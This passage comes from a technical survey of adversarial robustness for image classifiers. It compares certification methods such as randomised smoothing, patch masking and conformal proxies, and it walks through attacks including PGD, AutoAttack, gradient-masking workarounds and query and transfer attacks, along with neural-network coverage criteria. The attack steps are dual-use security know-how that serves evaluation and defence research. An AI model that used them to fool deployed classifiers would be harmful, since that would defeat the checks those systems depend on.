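| Cohen and colleagues | no | 67.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% |
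| *Denoised Smoothing* | yes | 60.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% | – |
| DRT (2021) | no | 52.2% | 46.8% | 44.4% | 30.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | yes | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |

The best earlier result at a radius of 0.5 was 57.0%, so the diffusion pipeline gained 14 percentage points. With 1,000 test photographs, the margin of error is about three points, far too small to explain the gain. Part of the gain comes from a stronger classifier and extra training data, both of which the earlier methods lacked. BEiT-L alone gets 88.6% of unaltered photographs right, so smoothing at this noise level lowers accuracy by about six points.

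The advantage disappears at larger radii. Carlini and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy on ImageNet up to a radius of 2, but in their own comparison DRT is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0, and ten points ahead at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, so the denoiser has less of the original image to work with.

Other groups may not get the same results from the same components. Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of BEiT-L and certified 54.3% of photographs at a radius of 1.0, using σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies per picture. Zargarbashi and colleagues later used the same setup, noise level and number of copies, but certified only 48.2% at a radius of 0.75, even though a smaller radius is easier to certify. The two groups may have scaled the pixel values or the noise differently.

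Certification is also slow. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller diffusion model and classifier, the pipeline of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 images per second on an A100 GPU. Certifying one test image with 100,000 noisy copies therefore takes about two minutes, and certifying the full test set of 10,000 images takes about two weeks.

### Certificates from a pre-trained latent space

A more recent method, from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026), replaces the vote with a formula. It starts with a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called its latent representation. It fine-tunes the encoder so that each class's representations form a roughly Gaussian cloud, then fits an ellipsoid to each cloud. A new picture gets the label of the nearest ellipsoid, after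 adjustments for the ellipsoid's size and for how common the class is.

For ellipsoids, a closed-form formula gives the distance a representation can move before the label changes. Dividing this distance by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the encoder stretches changes near the picture, gives how far the picture can change without changing the label.

The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the stretch factor. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate this factor with CLEVER, a statistical method that extrapolates from sampled gradients. If the encoder is steeper somewhere that the samples missed, the estimate is too low and the reported radius is too large. Randomised smoothing limits its probability of error to 0.001, but this method has no stated limit, so its results are better described as estimated radii than as proofs.

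The theory also allows for clouds that aren't exactly Gaussian. If the true distribution of representations differs from the fitted one by at most ε in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2). A divergence of 0.02 could lower certified accuracy by up to ten percentage points. This bound applies to the average over all pictures and doesn't identify which ones lose their certificate.

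On ImageNet, the method reached 45.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 and 31.1% at 2.0. Emmanouilidis and colleagues list 67.0% and 42.2% for DensePure, a diffusion method from 2022. They report that their own method is 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion pipelines. It took 2.7 minutes per image, against 25.6 for the pipeline of Carlini and colleagues and 36.5 for DensePure, which gives ratios of 9.4 and 13.4. Ordinary randomised smoothing took 3.0 minutes, so most of the saving comes from leaving out the diffusion model. Compared with ordinary smoothing, the method saves only a tenth of the time and gives up a real guarantee, so it is a poor choice unless its higher accuracy matters more.

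### Masked copies and patch attacks

A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone, so it falls outside a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball. Researchers model it as a patch attack, in which the attacker may set the pixels in one square region of limited size to any values. Here the copies can hide parts of the image instead of adding noise. If a copy hides the whole patch, it is identical to the clean image with the same part hidden, so the network must give the same answer for both.

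In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of certification on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters. The network labels many copies of each image, and the most common label is the final prediction. Each copy shows only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide, which moves one pixel across the 224-pixel image from one copy to the next.

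A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips, so the attacker controls at most 50 votes. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. If "golden retriever" has 170 votes and "cat" has 40, the attacker can at best narrow the result to 120 against 90. If the votes are 150 against 60, the attacker could make "cat" win by 110 to 100. A more precise analysis checks each patch position separately and counts only the votes that a patch there can affect.

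The paper's own method, CostCert, certifies that the correct label stays among the top k labels. Suppose 17 copies give nine votes to "panda", four to "dog" and four to "cat", and the attacker controls three of the panda votes. Moving those votes leaves panda with six. To push panda into third place, the attacker must raise both dog and cat to six, which takes four votes, and only three are available. Earlier methods compared panda with each rival separately, in effect counting the same three votes for both rivals, so they couldn't guarantee that panda would stay in the top two.

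| Patch size, share of image | Correct label certified as first | Correct label certified among first five |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 46.1% | 69.6% |
| 2% | 41.0% | 66.4% |
| 3% | 37.0% | 64.0% |

Without an attack, the correct label ranked first for 70.3% of photographs and in the top five for 87.7%. CostCert gives the same first-place figures as the simpler comparison.

Accuracy on clean photographs suffers because each vote comes from a strip that shows less than a tenth of the picture. Masking methods instead hide a small area and show the rest. They use a set of masks chosen so that any patch of the given size fits completely under at least one. A clean picture gets a certificate if the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks.

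If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask hides it completely. The network labels that masked copy correctly, and still does when any second mask is added. A wrong label can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of those masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. The defence can therefore find the correct label without knowing where the patch is.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on ImageNet with a vision transformer. PatchCURE, an existing masking method, labelled over 81% of clean photographs correctly and certified 63.5% for patches 16 pixels wide and 53.4% for patches 32 pixels wide. The best voting method in the comparison labelled 71.4% of clean photographs correctly and certified 50.9% and 41.2% for the same two patch sizes.

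PatchCURE's certificate assumes that the picture is clean, but a deployed camera may photograph a sign that already has a sticker on it. If the sticker has changed the answer, the copy that hides it gets a different answer from the others and the check fails. MRCert uses up to four masks to certify such pictures too. In a test with real attacks and 16-pixel patches, it certified 35.1% of the successfully attacked photographs, while PatchCURE certified none. But its certified accuracy on clean photographs fell to 57.8% for 16-pixel patches and 39.5% for 32-pixel ones. Checking the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one GPU, or about 2.4 seconds per photograph.

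Patch certificates have no failure probability and hold whatever the patch contains, but they cover only one patch, up to the stated size. A sticker takes up more of the image as a car approaches, so a certificate for a distant sign may no longer apply at close range. With two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, neither PatchCURE nor the voting method could certify any 224-pixel image. A patch certificate also gives no protection against a slight change to every pixel.

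### Guarantees about random inputs

Conformal methods are more general, because they need only examples drawn at random from the same source. Suppose a tester draws 999 random pictures from the perturbation set around the retriever photograph and records the margin for each. One more random picture has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a margin below all the others. If the smallest recorded margin is positive, the tester can say with 99.9% probability that the next random picture will be labelled correctly. This takes 999 runs for a network of any size. The statistical method in NNV, the verifier that lost points in 2025, gives this type of guarantee.

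But an attacker looks for a harmful change instead of drawing one at random. Suppose the margin responds equally strongly to each of the 150,528 input values. The worst change within the ℓ∞ radius moves every value in the harmful direction, while the effects of a random change mostly cancel out. The worst change then lowers the margin by 672 times the standard deviation of a random change's effect. If the margin is ten of these standard deviations above zero, an attacker needs only 1.5% of the permitted radius to reverse the answer. A random change has a chance of about 1 in 10²³ of reversing it, so testing more random pictures wouldn't reveal the problem.

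Randomised smoothing also uses random samples, but only to estimate the vote. Its theorem then covers every change within the radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues combine the two ideas to avoid the 2,000 runs per picture that their ordinary smoothing needs. Their proxy certificate runs the network once on a noisy copy of the picture, which passes if the network's score for the label is above a threshold.

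They set the threshold with 200 to 500 unlabelled photographs. For each one they compute the full smoothing certificate, then count how often the proxy approves a picture that the full certificate rejects. With n photographs and k such cases, the threshold is acceptable if (k + 1)/(n + 1) stays below a limit. The target is a false-approval rate of 5%, but the limit has to be stricter because an attacker can also make approval more likely. By the smoothing formula, it is

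Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

where r is the radius. With 500 photographs and σ = 0.5, this allows 12 cases at a radius of 0.14 but only one at 0.5. At 0.75 the limit is 0.08%, and even zero cases would give 1/501, or 0.2%, so no threshold qualifies. This is consistent with the ResNet-50 results, which stop at 0.5. Spending up to 20,000 runs on each calibration photograph makes a radius of 0.75 possible.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, full smoothing | Certified accuracy, proxy | Measured false approvals |
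|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.3% |

The certificate takes one run instead of 1,950. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. Users can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a picture. At a radius of 0.14, this took 829 runs on average and approved slightly more pictures than full smoothing alone, possibly because some approvals were false.

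On average over future photographs and choices of calibration set, the proxy guarantees that at most 5% of photographs will be approved even though an attack has changed their label. The 5% is a share of all photographs, not of the approved ones. At a radius of 0.14 the proxy approved 56% of photographs, so the guarantee would allow almost one approval in eleven to be false. The measured rate of false approvals was lower.

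Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses where a limited error rate is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets. For security, it is a more serious weakness that the guarantee holds only on average across photographs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 5% of all photographs is equivalent to about 50 entire classes, and the guarantee wouldn't rule out failures concentrated in a few classes. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can alter each photograph but can't influence which ones arrive. An attacker who finds a class on which the proxy fails can keep submitting photographs from that class.

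## Do attacks scale to the largest classifiers, and when can their results be trusted?

To attack a classifier, a tester has to run it and, for most attacks, compute its gradients, which show how the output changes with each input value. Anyone who can train a network can do both, so testers can attack networks far too large for a verifier. It is harder to know what to conclude when an attack fails.

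### Projected gradient descent

Most evaluations start with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that Madry, Makelov and colleagues made standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For the retriever photograph and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, it works like this:

1. Start from a random picture in the perturbation set.
2. Run the network forward and compute the loss, which is high when "golden retriever" has a low score.
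3. Run it backward to find out how the loss responds to each of the 150,528 input values.
4. Move every value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
5. Move any value that has left the perturbation set back to its edge. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, and stop if the label changes.

Steps 3 to 5 fit into one line, where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and P the projection:

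x ← P(x + α × sign(∇L(x)))

Suppose one value in the photograph is 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, so it may vary between 116 and 124. PGD starts it at 122.5 and uses a step of 1. The loss rises with this value, so the first step takes it to 123.5 and the second to 124.5, which the projection cuts back to 124.

PGD can get stuck at a picture where every small step lowers the loss, even though another picture in the set has a higher loss. Restarting from other random points reduces this risk. Madry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points per image. They argued that attacks based on gradients are in some sense universal, because nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients.

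### What an attack costs

The cost of PGD is easy to predict:

images × restarts × steps × (one forward pass + one backward pass)

Attacking 5,000 ImageNet photographs with one start each and 100 steps takes 500,000 forward and 500,000 backward passes. A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, because the attack needs gradients only for the picture, not the weights. The whole attack therefore takes about as much computation as running the classifier a million times.

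ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications per photograph. ViT-22B needs about 5.6 trillion, since it uses each of its 22 billion parameters once for each of 256 image patches. On a GPU that sustains 300 trillion operations per second, the attack would take about ten hours for ViT-22B and half a minute for ResNet-50, though small networks rarely keep such a GPU fully busy. The computation the attack needs grows in proportion to the network's own, with no exponential term and no dependence on unstable neurons.

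Memory is rarely a problem either. PGD stores the network's intermediate values for one image at a time, and for ResNet-50 these take up well under a gigabyte.

Attacks take a lot of compute when a developer uses them in training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of one robust 197-million-parameter network attacked every training image with three PGD steps in each of 300 epochs. With 1.28 million training images, that is more than a billion attack steps, about 2,300 times as many as in the evaluation above. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) gives this compute as one reason adversarial training is hard to scale.

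### When the gradient misleads

A defence masks its gradients if it makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. This can happen by accident. The usual two-label loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), changes with the margin m at a rate of 1/(1 + eᵐ). For a margin of 5 the rate is 0.0067, which is enough to guide PGD. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 changes no picture's label, so the network is exactly as fragile as before, but the margin becomes 500 and the rate about 10⁻²¹⁷. This is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero and PGD doesn't move the picture.

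*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces a loss that avoids this problem. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 9, 4 and 1, the result is 5/8, and multiplying all three by 100 leaves it unchanged. One CIFAR-10 network labelled 79.67% of images correctly under an attack with the usual loss, and 41.16% under an attack with the new loss.

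Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found misleading gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference. In some defences, very deep computations make gradients shrink to nothing or explode. Others use operations without a useful gradient, such as rounding every input value to one of 16 levels. A tiny change in the input then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A tester can get around this by applying the rounding in the forward pass and ignoring it in the backward pass.

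Defences that add noise are also difficult to test, because their gradients change on every run. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each step, which takes 20 times as much computation. Their attacks reduced the robust accuracy of one randomised CIFAR-10 defence from the published 52.8% to 26.3%. The guarantee of randomised smoothing still holds, because it comes from a theorem rather than from the failure of an attack.

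If an attack that uses no gradients succeeds where PGD fails, or if PGD still fails when the radius is unlimited, the gradients are probably misleading. Athalye and colleagues listed five such warning signs, and researchers began to treat their absence as evidence that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against this because the five signs don't cover every case of gradient masking.

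### AutoAttack

Since each attack fails on some networks, Croce and Hein combined four of them into a fixed set called AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail:

- APGD-CE is PGD with the usual loss and an automatic step size. It takes 100 steps.
- APGD-T uses the new loss and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores, with 100 steps for each.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that produces one of those nine labels, again with 100 steps for each.
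- Square Attack changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's scores and runs it up to 5,000 times.

APGD adjusts its step size automatically because with a fixed one the loss often stops rising after a few steps, and a thousand more steps raise it little. It starts with a step size of twice the radius. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

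The table shows how many images three networks still labelled correctly under each attack.

| Network | Unaltered | Published robust accuracy | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 63.4% | 33.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

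The last network keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture can alter which values are kept, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient at nearby points. FAB-T found nothing, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did best. AutoAttack lowered the network's accuracy under attack from the published 52.4% to 18.5%. Even that was too high. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, now lists the same network at 7.4% after 30 restarts of Square Attack.

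Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks that use no randomness. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so two research groups that run it on the same network should get nearly the same number. This is the main reason it became the standard. A standard attack also helps because researchers who choose the attack for their own new defence have little incentive to choose a strong one.

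AutoAttack takes much longer than a single PGD attack. It runs the network roughly 8,800 times on an image that survives all four of its attacks, compared with 200 times for PGD with 100 steps. Testing 5,000 photographs on ViT-22B would take at most about 19 days on one GPU, or two and a half days on eight. The real time would be shorter, because AutoAttack stops testing an image as soon as one attack succeeds.

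The number of labels can also limit attacks. The original FAB attack computes a separate gradient for every label at each step, which is feasible for the ten labels of CIFAR-10 but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet. Targeting only nine labels keeps the amount of computation fixed, but on ImageNet it leaves the other 990 wrong labels untested.

### Attacks adapted to one defence

A fixed set of attacks can't anticipate every defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because a person has to study each defence and find its weak point.

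*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless uses AutoAttack as its leaderboard's standard test. To justify this, it requires that a defence generally have non-zero gradients, and that it not use randomness or solve an optimisation problem each time it labels a picture. The leaderboard also accepts results from adapted attacks, and lists the lowest known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure.

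The difference can change which network ranks first. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside an already trained network, appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the add-on's gradients with more useful ones lowered this to 73.10%, slightly less than without the add-on. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes the MeanSparse network as the most robust, at 75.28%, because its analysis uses only the AutoAttack column.

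### Robust ImageNet classifiers in 2026

For ImageNet, RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the same as in the retriever problem, and tests 5,000 photographs from the validation set. The table shows some entries from the list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. Most of the parameter counts come from Reznik and colleagues. Swin-L and ViT-B are vision transformers, while ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-50 are convolutional.

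| Network | Parameters | Unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swin-L (MIMIR training) | 197 million | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Swin-L (ARES training) | 197 million | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| ViT-B with convolutional first layers | 87 million | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 26 million | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 26 million | 76.52% | 0.00% |

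The ordinary ResNet-50 in the last row labeled 3,826 of the 5,000 photographs correctly, and AutoAttack found adversarial examples for all 3,826.

The order at the top means little, because the first Swin-L leads the second by only six photographs out of 5,000. On a different sample of 1,000 photographs, Reznik and colleagues report the reverse order, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 61.4% for the first and 62.3% for the second. A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so robust accuracies from different samples shouldn't be compared closely.

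These leaders seem to be current, because Bunzel's July 2026 analysis covers 30 ImageNet entries whose average accuracy on unaltered photographs, 73.12%, exactly matches that of the full list above. Given this match, the 30 "robust models" must include the ordinary ResNet-50 by mistake. Bunzel reports that one ImageNet entry beats the ordinary version of its own design by 0.39 points, and this entry appears to be the ordinary network itself. Bunzel's figure for the average accuracy lost to robust training, 8.5 points for networks of the same design, is therefore slightly too small.

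The leaderboard doesn't include the largest robust networks. Wang claims record robust accuracy under AutoAttack for networks much larger than any it lists, trained on web-scale data.

For networks with ordinary adversarial training, a simple attack is nearly as strong as the full AutoAttack set. Reznik and colleagues list results for 21 robust ImageNet classifiers with up to 198 million parameters. The share of images that survived 100-step PGD was only 1.1 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the share that survived AutoAttack, and the two attacks ranked the networks almost identically.

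### When only the outputs are visible

A company that offers a classifier as an online service doesn't usually reveal its weights, so an outsider can't compute gradients directly. The outsider could estimate a gradient by changing each input value slightly and measuring how the scores change, but one gradient for an ImageNet photograph would take 150,528 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

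Query-based attacks such as Square Attack avoid this by trying random changes, but they need many queries and miss many failures. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 in Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack alone lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 46.8% with up to 5,000 queries per photograph, while all four attacks together lowered it to 27.6%. Square Attack found fewer than half of the known failures. Testing 5,000 photographs this way could take up to 25 million queries. If a service charged a tenth of a cent per query, that would cost $25,000, and the service could detect and block the unusual traffic.

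A query-based search is easier when it has fewer values to vary. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator controlled by only 130 numbers to search for pictures on which two robust classifiers disagree. Each search used only the classifiers' outputs and tried 22 pictures per round for up to 500 rounds, or at most 11,000 pictures. The four target classifiers had between 45 and 198 million parameters. After 2,688 searches, the researchers had 991 of the 1,008 pictures they wanted, and a few more runs supplied the rest.

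They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On pictures made to exploit a particular classifier, that classifier's answers matched individual people's choices about half the time, as guessing would, whereas the majority choice of other participants matched them 85 to 87% of the time. These pictures aren't small changes to test photographs, so they don't lower any classifier's robust accuracy. They show that high robust accuracy is little evidence of how a classifier handles pictures outside the perturbation sets.

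An attacker can also avoid queries almost entirely with a transferred attack. They create adversarial examples on a surrogate, a network whose weights they have, and submit them to the target. The compute needed depends on the surrogate's size, so attacking even a very large target takes little compute if the surrogate is small. Success depends on whether the two networks make similar mistakes.

Transfer attacks can work very well when the networks are closely related. One CIFAR-10 defence on RobustBench extends a large existing network with a block that solves a differential equation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. Adversarial examples made on the existing network and transferred to the defended one lowered this to 64.20%. That is below the existing network's own robust accuracy of 66.56%, so the defence had mainly hidden the gradients.

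This case was unusually easy because the surrogate was the core of the target, so we can't infer from it how often examples made on a ResNet-50 would fool an unrelated classifier a thousand times larger. Madry and colleagues found that their best networks were considerably more resistant to attacks made without direct access to the network than to the strongest gradient attacks. A low success rate for transferred examples is therefore poor evidence of robustness, because an attacker who obtains the weights can succeed much more often.

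### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows only that one search, with a given number of steps and restarts, found no adversarial example. Adding restarts doesn't give a known level of confidence, as adding trials to a statistical sample does, because even a thousand restarts can all fail for the same reason, such as a gradient of zero.

AutoAttack's accuracy can be checked on a few networks that have both an attack result and a proof. RobustBench lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 32.64% under attack and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. An MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests had 93.96% under attack and a proven 93.32%. AutoAttack can therefore have missed failures on at most 0.4% of the images for the first network and 0.64% for the second. But the developers trained both networks to be easy to verify, which may also make them easy to attack thoroughly.

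Large classifiers don't have such proofs, so confidence in an attack's result has to depend on how testers carried it out. The evidence is fairly good for a standard design with ordinary adversarial training if several different attacks agree and more steps and restarts barely change the result. It is weak for a new defence with unusual components that only its developers have tested.

With small changes to the images, AutoAttack makes the leading Swin-L misclassify about 19 of every 100 photographs that it would otherwise get right. The network misclassifies another 21 without any attack. It resisted every attack on the remaining 60, but nobody has proved that it is robust on any particular number of them.

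## Do software-testing methods work on large networks?

Attacks look for failures, but software testers usually also measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test has run. Code coverage is useless for a neural network because every picture passes through the same code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input reached 100% code coverage on most of the networks tested, and proposed counting the neurons that the tests activate instead.

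Counting neurons is easy even in very large networks. It is much less clear whether the count says anything about robustness.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. Take a network with four neurons and two test pictures:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retriever | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
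| Cat | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

With t = 0, the tests cover neurons 1, 2 and 3, so coverage is 75%. With t = 0.5, they cover only neurons 1 and 3, and coverage is 50%.

The method scales as well as the classifier itself, because it takes one forward pass per picture and one bit of storage per neuron. For the 9 million neurons of ResNet-50, that storage is about 1.1 MB.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold, the activation level above which a neuron counts as covered. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), unaltered test images covered 95% of the neurons in a 56-layer CIFAR-10 ResNet at a threshold of 0, 27% at 0.2 and 1.3% at 0.75. A low threshold makes full coverage too easy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost every neuron.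 A high threshold leaves most neurons uncovered, and the tester can't tell whether any realistic picture would cover them.

Researchers also count neurons differently. Harel-Canada and colleagues count 532,490 in their 56-layer ResNet, treating each filter at each image position as a separate neuron. Pei and colleagues count only 132,057 across 15 networks, some of them ImageNet classifiers. They probably treated each filter as a single neuron, because VGG-16 alone has 13.6 million if each position counts. Coverage figures from the two papers therefore aren't comparable.

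### Finer criteria and what they store

DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, is based on how strongly each neuron responds. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training pictures and divides this range into k equal sections. If a neuron ranges from 0 to 10 and k is 5, tests with outputs of 1, 1.5 and 7 cover two of its five sections. Another criterion, neuron boundary coverage, counts outputs that fall outside the training range.

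Kim (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compares whole pictures instead, using each picture's activation trace, which is the set of outputs from a chosen group of neurons. Kim proposes that a good test should differ from the training data, but not too much. Yan, Tao and colleagues describe one version of the surprise measure in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). It divides the distance to the nearest training trace with the same label by the distance to the nearest one with a different label. Distances of 2 and 8 give a surprise of 0.25, while 6 and 4 give 1.5. To calculate coverage, the tester divides a range of surprise values into buckets and counts how many contain a test.

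Neural coverage, or NLC, measures how the neurons in a layer vary together. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposed it as an improvement on criteria that look at neurons one at a time. For a layer of m neurons, it is

(1/m²) × the sum of |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)| over all pairs i, j

where cov is the covariance of two neurons' outputs across the tests. The total for the network is the sum over its layers.

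Another family of coverage criteria comes from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which is used for avionics software. Suppose a program acts only if conditions A and B are both true. Testing it with both true, and then with only A changed to false, shows that A affects the decision on its own. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts this idea to neurons. In its sign-sign version, two tests cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if both neurons change sign between the tests while all others in the first neuron's layer keep theirs.

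The table shows how much storage each criterion needs for the ResNet-50 layer of 200,704 neurons whose coefficient matrix took up 121 GB during verification. The figures are based on k = 10, four bytes per number and 1.28 million training photographs.

| Criterion | What the tester stores | Storage for this layer |
|---|---|---:|
| Neuron coverage | one bit per neuron | 25 KB |
| k-multisection coverage | two limits and k bits per neuron | 1.9 MB |
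| Sign-sign coverage | one bit per connected pair | about 14 MB |
| NLC | one number per pair of neurons in the layer | 161 GB |
| Surprise adequacy | one trace per training picture | 1.0 TB |

Testers can reduce the two largest figures. Averaging each filter's values over the image leaves 64 values in this layer, so NLC needs a table of only 64 by 64 numbers. For surprise adequacy, they can choose a smaller layer, such as the 2,048 values just before ResNet-50's output layer, which would take up 10.5 GB for the whole training set. Traces from a layer of 100 neurons for all 60,000 MNIST training images take up 24 MB.

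Four of the five criteria need one forward pass per test, and k-multisection coverage and surprise adequacy also need one pass over the training set. The fifth, sign-sign coverage, requires the tester to compare every pair of tests. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, put the work at |S| × (|S| − 1) × m² for |S| tests and m neurons in the network, and left this criterion out of their experiments on language models.

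Finding suitable tests is even harder, because two ordinary photographs will almost never differ in the sign of exactly one neuron out of 200,704. A tester has to construct such pairs.

### Concolic testing

Concolic testing combines concrete runs of a program with symbolic reasoning about it. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the first version for neural networks, in a tool called DeepConcolic. To cover a neuron that no test has activated, a tester can proceed as follows:

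1. Run the network on an existing picture and record which neurons are on.
2. Write down the conditions under which the earlier neurons keep their states but the target neuron switches on.
3. Use a linear program to find the closest picture that meets these conditions.
4. Run the network on the new picture to confirm the result, and check its label.

To try to switch on a neuron, a tester can fix the on/off states of all earlier neurons to match those for a given picture. Solving one linear program then shows whether the neuron can switch on under that pattern, without an exponential search. But the program needs a condition for every earlier neuron, so programs for the later layers of ResNet-50 would have millions of conditions. The network also has 9 million neurons to target, and one attempt per neuron would take 104 days even at a second each. If a program has no solution, the neuron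 may still switch on under a different on/off pattern, so the tester has to try again from another picture.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* recommends linear programs only for small and medium-sized networks. For larger ones, with up to millions of neurons, it uses gradient descent. This is essentially an attack that targets a neuron instead of a label, and like any gradient attack, it can miss a solution that exists.

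Measuring the MC/DC coverage of an existing test set is easier than generating new tests. DNNCov, a tool from *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022), reports MC/DC and five other coverage criteria. Usman and colleagues tried it on three LeNets, a 20-layer ResNet and TaxiNet, a network for autonomous systems. The LeNets and the ResNet are far smaller than the usual ImageNet classifiers.

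### Does higher coverage find more failures?

DeepXplore uses several networks trained for the same task. It starts with a picture that they all classify the same way and uses gradients to change it until one of them classifies it differently, while also trying to activate an inactive neuron. If two networks classify a picture differently, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label it. The method can't detect a mistake that all the networks share.

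Pei and colleagues found an average of one such disagreement per second on a laptop. In one example, a driving network steered correctly on a photograph but turned towards a guardrail on a slightly darker version. The generated inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs and 33.2% higher than adversarial inputs. Retraining on the generated inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

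These results show that the search finds errors, but not that coverage helps it, because DeepXplore also searches directly for disagreement between networks. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the fault-detection results of high-coverage testing were more likely due to the adversarial part of the search than to coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by adding a coverage goal to two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and varying the goal's weight. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks with 478 to 563,210 neurons. Each network labels MNIST digits, labels CIFAR-10 images or steers a car. The table shows how coverage correlated with three desirable properties across 64 combinations of network, attack and measurement setting. A correlation of at least 0.7 counts as strong.

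| Property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predicted labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong correlations with attack success came from the same MNIST network. As the weight of the coverage goal rose from 0 to 100,000, average attack success fell from 65% to 35%. Some decline was to be expected, because optimizing an attack for two goals limits how well it can meet either one.

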